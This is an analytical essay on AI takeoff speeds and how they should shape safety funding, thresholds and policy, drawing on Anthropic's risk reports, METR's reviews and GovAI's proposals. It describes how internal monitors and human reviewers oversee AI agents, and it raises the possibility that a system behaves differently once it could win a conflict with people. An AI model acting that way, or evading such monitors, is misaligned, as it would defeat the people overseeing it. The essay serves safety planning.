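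However, the book's argument does not depend on a jump. A jump would only make the last harmless system and the first dangerous one less alike. If each system is only slightly more capable than the one before, a method that works on the last harmless system has a reasonable chance of working on the first dangerous one. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a system might start to behave differently as soon as it could win a conflict with people, even if its abilities had grown only a little. That possibility is a good reason to be wary of reassuring tests near the danger point, whether takeoff is fast or slow.

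It is also hard to say what safety researchers should do to prepare for a jump. The resulting system would have no close predecessor to study, and much of what they learn from current models may not apply to it. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international agreement to stop development, and do not offer a better research programme. Treating a jump as the main case therefore favours preventing or containing dangerous training runs over studying today's models.

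### Planning for a jump as a tail risk

Christiano's earlier view, that slightly weaker systems would transform the world before the most powerful ones arrived, supports different plans. If he was right, researchers can learn a lot from the best current models and use them in safety work, and governments will be paying attention by the time the most important decisions arrive. A team that plans only for a jump may give up these advantages, because it has little reason to study systems it considers irrelevant.

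Garfinkel thinks the probability of sudden emergence is one of the biggest cruxes in how worried people should be about AI, and that it should affect which scenarios researchers concentrate on. A reader asked him what people would do differently if everyone's probability tripled. Garfinkel hoped this would change how much attention AI risk got, but he did not have a much more concrete answer. The reader guessed that it should change what people do by no more than about 10%. Most people's choice of work also depends on which problems they can make progress on and what they are good at, and some work is useful either way.

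People who treat a jump as a tail risk can still worry about AI. Mother Jones quotes Christiano as saying in November that there was "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. The magazine calls such a short timeline an outlier, even among people who worry about these risks.

### How much a fast continuous takeoff changes

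A fast continuous takeoff could create most of the same practical problems as a jump, because trial and error can stop working even if no model skips a level of ability. Suppose a laboratory needs three months to find and fix a dangerous fault, and each generation of models brings as much progress as a year did at the old rate. At the old rate, the laboratory can go through this process four times before the next generation arrives. If progress doubles in speed, it can go through it only twice. If ten years of progress take six months, a new generation arrives every 18 days, and the model is five generations out of date by the time the fix is ready.

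AI could also speed up the search for faults. That would solve the problem only if safety research sped up about as much as other AI research, which is doubtful wherever people have to check the results.

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that a project could gain a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world without a jump. Even a short lead, such as the seven-day lead in the earlier example, can be enough if progress is fast and rivals cannot copy the leader's work.

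Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that takeoff speed greatly affects what safety work should look like. If takeoff is slow, many more people will be working on safety when it matters most, and they will be able to study systems much like the dangerous ones. Early researchers should then prepare for that larger effort. If takeoff is fast, early researchers may have to solve the problem themselves with the ideas they already have. By November 2026 Shlegeris put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Superintelligence that soon would leave little time to recruit and train a larger workforce, even if progress stayed continuous.

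In a fast continuous takeoff, developers can still stop at an intermediate system and study it, if competition allows. Before a jump they have no such system, so they need to have precautions in place before the training run that produces the jump.

### Dividing a budget between the scenarios

A simple model shows how probability and usefulness combine. Suppose a funder divides her budget between preparing for a jump and preparing for everything else. She gives a jump a 10% chance, and she thinks a unit of effort is worth twice as much if a jump is coming, because nobody will have time to make up for missing preparations. She also assumes logarithmic returns, so each doubling of the spending on a scenario adds the same benefit. If x is the share of the budget that goes to a jump, the expected benefit is

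0.1 × 2 × ln(x) + 0.9 × ln(1 − x)

At the best split, moving a dollar in either direction gains nothing, so 0.2/x = 0.9/(1 − x) and x = 0.2/1.1, or about 18%. The table varies the probability of a jump and the leverage, meaning how much more a unit of effort is worth if a jump happens.

| Probability of a jump | Leverage 0.5 | Leverage 1 | Leverage 2 | Leverage 5 | Leverage 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
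| 2% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 9% | 17% |
| 5% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 21% | 34% |
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 36% | 53% |
| 28% | 16% | 28% | 44% | 66% | 80% |

Preparing for a jump gets more than half the budget only if the leverage is greater than the odds against a jump, which are 9 to 1 at 10% probability and 19 to 1 at 5%. The leverage could be below 1 if preparations made without a similar system to study would probably fail.

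Leverage raises the share the funder should spend on preparing for a jump only if it means that a given amount of preparation prevents more harm. If it means only that each dollar buys twice as much preparation, the best share goes back to 10%. Since ln(2x) equals ln(2) + ln(x), the doubling adds the same benefit however she splits her money.

The same formula lets us check the guess by Garfinkel's reader. With a leverage of 2, a jump's share of the budget rises from about 10% to 26% when its probability triples from 5% to 15%. That shifts about a sixth of the budget, which is more than the reader guessed but leaves most of the plan unchanged.

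If the funder divides "everything else" into fast continuous takeoff and gradual progress, most of the money should go to fast continuous takeoff. The earlier middle estimates were 5% for a jump, 57% for fast continuous takeoff and 38% for gradual progress. If effort is worth twice as much in either of the fast scenarios as in gradual progress, their shares of the budget are about 6%, 70% and 23%. These budgets overlap, because protecting models from theft and being able to stop a training run are useful in both a jump and a fast continuous takeoff. The funder can therefore get much of her protection against a jump from money she would have spent anyway.

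### What to watch

The clearest sign that jumps are more likely than they seemed would be a single model scoring far above the trend on several established measures. Since GPT-4, the largest step on Epoch's public index has been equal to about a year of past progress. I would raise my probability of a jump noticeably after a step equal to three years, even though AI Impacts would not count it as a moderate discontinuity.

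To assess the feedback loop, planners should compare data from several companies. OpenAI published its own data in November 2026. Mother Jones reports that the company found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress, on a measure similar to the one METR used, although many of its employees were using AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. The contrast with Anthropic is a reason not to base industry-wide plans on one company's figures.

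Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes Anthropic's automation index, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. The 26% is the share of R&D work at AL4, where Claude can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people oversee it. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area by August. Reaching it in even one would be a sensible trigger for an outside review.

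Another useful measure is whether people can keep up with the work they are supposed to supervise. About 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. The company's research and engineering agents made more than a billion decisions that month, and an online monitor blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flagged one or two transcripts per thousand, and about 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers. If the number of agents grew twentyfold and nothing else changed, reviewers would face 1,000 such cases a week. A company could decide in advance how many cases its reviewers can examine properly and limit the number of agents to match.

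### Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven acceleration

Anthropic set a threshold of this kind at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez explains that, by then, the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its August risk report than in the public one that the speed-up was still below a factor of two. In the private version, the company said its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that it was "plausible" that the true speed-up was above two.

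METR reviewed the report in November and agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold already. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher whom thezvi quotes, read her colleagues' separate assessment of Anthropic's progress and concluded that the company appeared to have crossed it. When Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, it announced no response, Rodriguez reports, and said only that it was evaluating the implications.

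Low risk is consistent with a crossed threshold, since an early warning should come while risk is still low. But the crossing took too long to recognise. Nearly four months passed between 15 July and the announcement, and if Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, the models gained almost eight months of progress at the old rate in that time.

Anthropic wrote the threshold, revised it before the August report, took the measurements and interpreted them. Outside review can correct for some of this. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. But companies still decide how much reviewers may see, and reviewers may have conflicts of interest. Mother Jones notes that one co-author of METR's November report received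 a job offer from Anthropic during the project and turned it down. METR's updated policy would require anyone in that position to withdraw from the project.

### Setting a threshold early enough

Because measurement and preparation take time, a threshold has to be well below the level that worries people. Suppose a company's speed-up rises by 0.1 every month, its measurements are three months late, and better security takes six months to install. To have the security ready when the speed-up reaches 2, the company has to start when the true figure is 1.4. Its latest measurement will then be 1.1, which is too close to 1 to be sure there has been any speed-up. Companies should therefore begin slow preparations without waiting for a measurement, and keep measured thresholds for steps they can take within days, such as restricting agents' permissions.

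Planners can also set a threshold as a probability. On a rough reading of METR's estimate and confidence interval, there was about a 40% chance that Anthropic's pace had more than doubled. That would have triggered a rule set at a 25% chance, but not one that required proof of a doubling.

Thresholds give little protection against a jump, because one training run could take a system past both the warning level and the danger level. So precautions against a jump have to apply to every large training run, even when the recent trend looks ordinary. For example, a developer could test each new model on an isolated network before letting it work on the company's own systems.

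### GovAI's proposals for an intelligence explosion

In September 2026, the AI policy institute GovAI published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which sets out measures governments could prepare in advance. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and senior figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to Olson, they regard an intelligence explosion as far from certain, because limited computing power, long training runs, diminishing returns or tasks that are hard to automate could prevent one. But they warn that once one begins, "the window for action may close".

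They want governments to know much more about what happens inside AI companies. Auditors would work within the companies, and the companies would have to report how fast AI is progressing, how much of the research AI does, how they divide their research spending and whether AI systems influence high-stakes research decisions.

Other proposals would let governments slow an explosion or limit its dangers. They include safety requirements for continued development, a limit on how fast capabilities grow, secure and isolated research environments, and a way to shut down dangerous experiments. The paper also recommends international agreements to pace progress if necessary, with verification tools developed in advance. Governments would have emergency plans for major cyberattacks, biological threats, job disruption and loss of control over AI.

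These measures differ in how much they depend on the shape of takeoff. A speed limit needs a timely measure of capabilities, which Anthropic's experience suggests will be hard to get, and it cannot respond to a jump until after it has happened. Isolated research environments are useful even without warning. Emergency plans help in every scenario, though they can only limit the damage.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that a government cannot always wait for more capable AI systems to solve these problems, because some challenges will arise before such help is available and some opportunities to deal with later challenges will close early. Verification is a plausible example, since countries may find it harder to agree on inspections once one of them has a large lead.

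### The cost of acting early

Early action can delay useful technology, and a false alarm can make people less willing to respond to the next one. A company that slows down alone may also lose its position to less careful rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in the blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds this concern in the documents Anthropic prepared for investors. By his reading, the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does, and it expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to automate its own development. A threshold that required Anthropic to slow down alone would therefore conflict with its business plan.

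This objection is much stronger against some measures than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pausing development costs 100 units, preparing to pause costs 5, and there is a 25% chance that a warning will make a pause necessary. Preparing now and pausing only after a warning has an expected cost of 30 units, compared with 100 for pausing immediately. In a fast continuous takeoff, preparing first may work nearly as well as pausing immediately, provided the warning comes in time.

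The cheaper plan fails if AI capabilities jump without warning. If the chance of that is 5%, and an immediate pause would certainly prevent the resulting catastrophe, the pause is worth the extra 70 units when the catastrophe would cost more than 1,400 units, or 14 times as much as the pause. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that human extinction easily exceeds that threshold.

The weak point is the assumption that a pause would prevent the catastrophe. If a jump depends on an undiscovered insight, a temporary pause may only postpone it. Chips could also accumulate during the pause, making progress more abrupt when development resumes. An immediate pause is therefore worth the extra sacrifice only if people can use the time to agree on lasting limits, or to find safety methods that work without a similar system to test them on.
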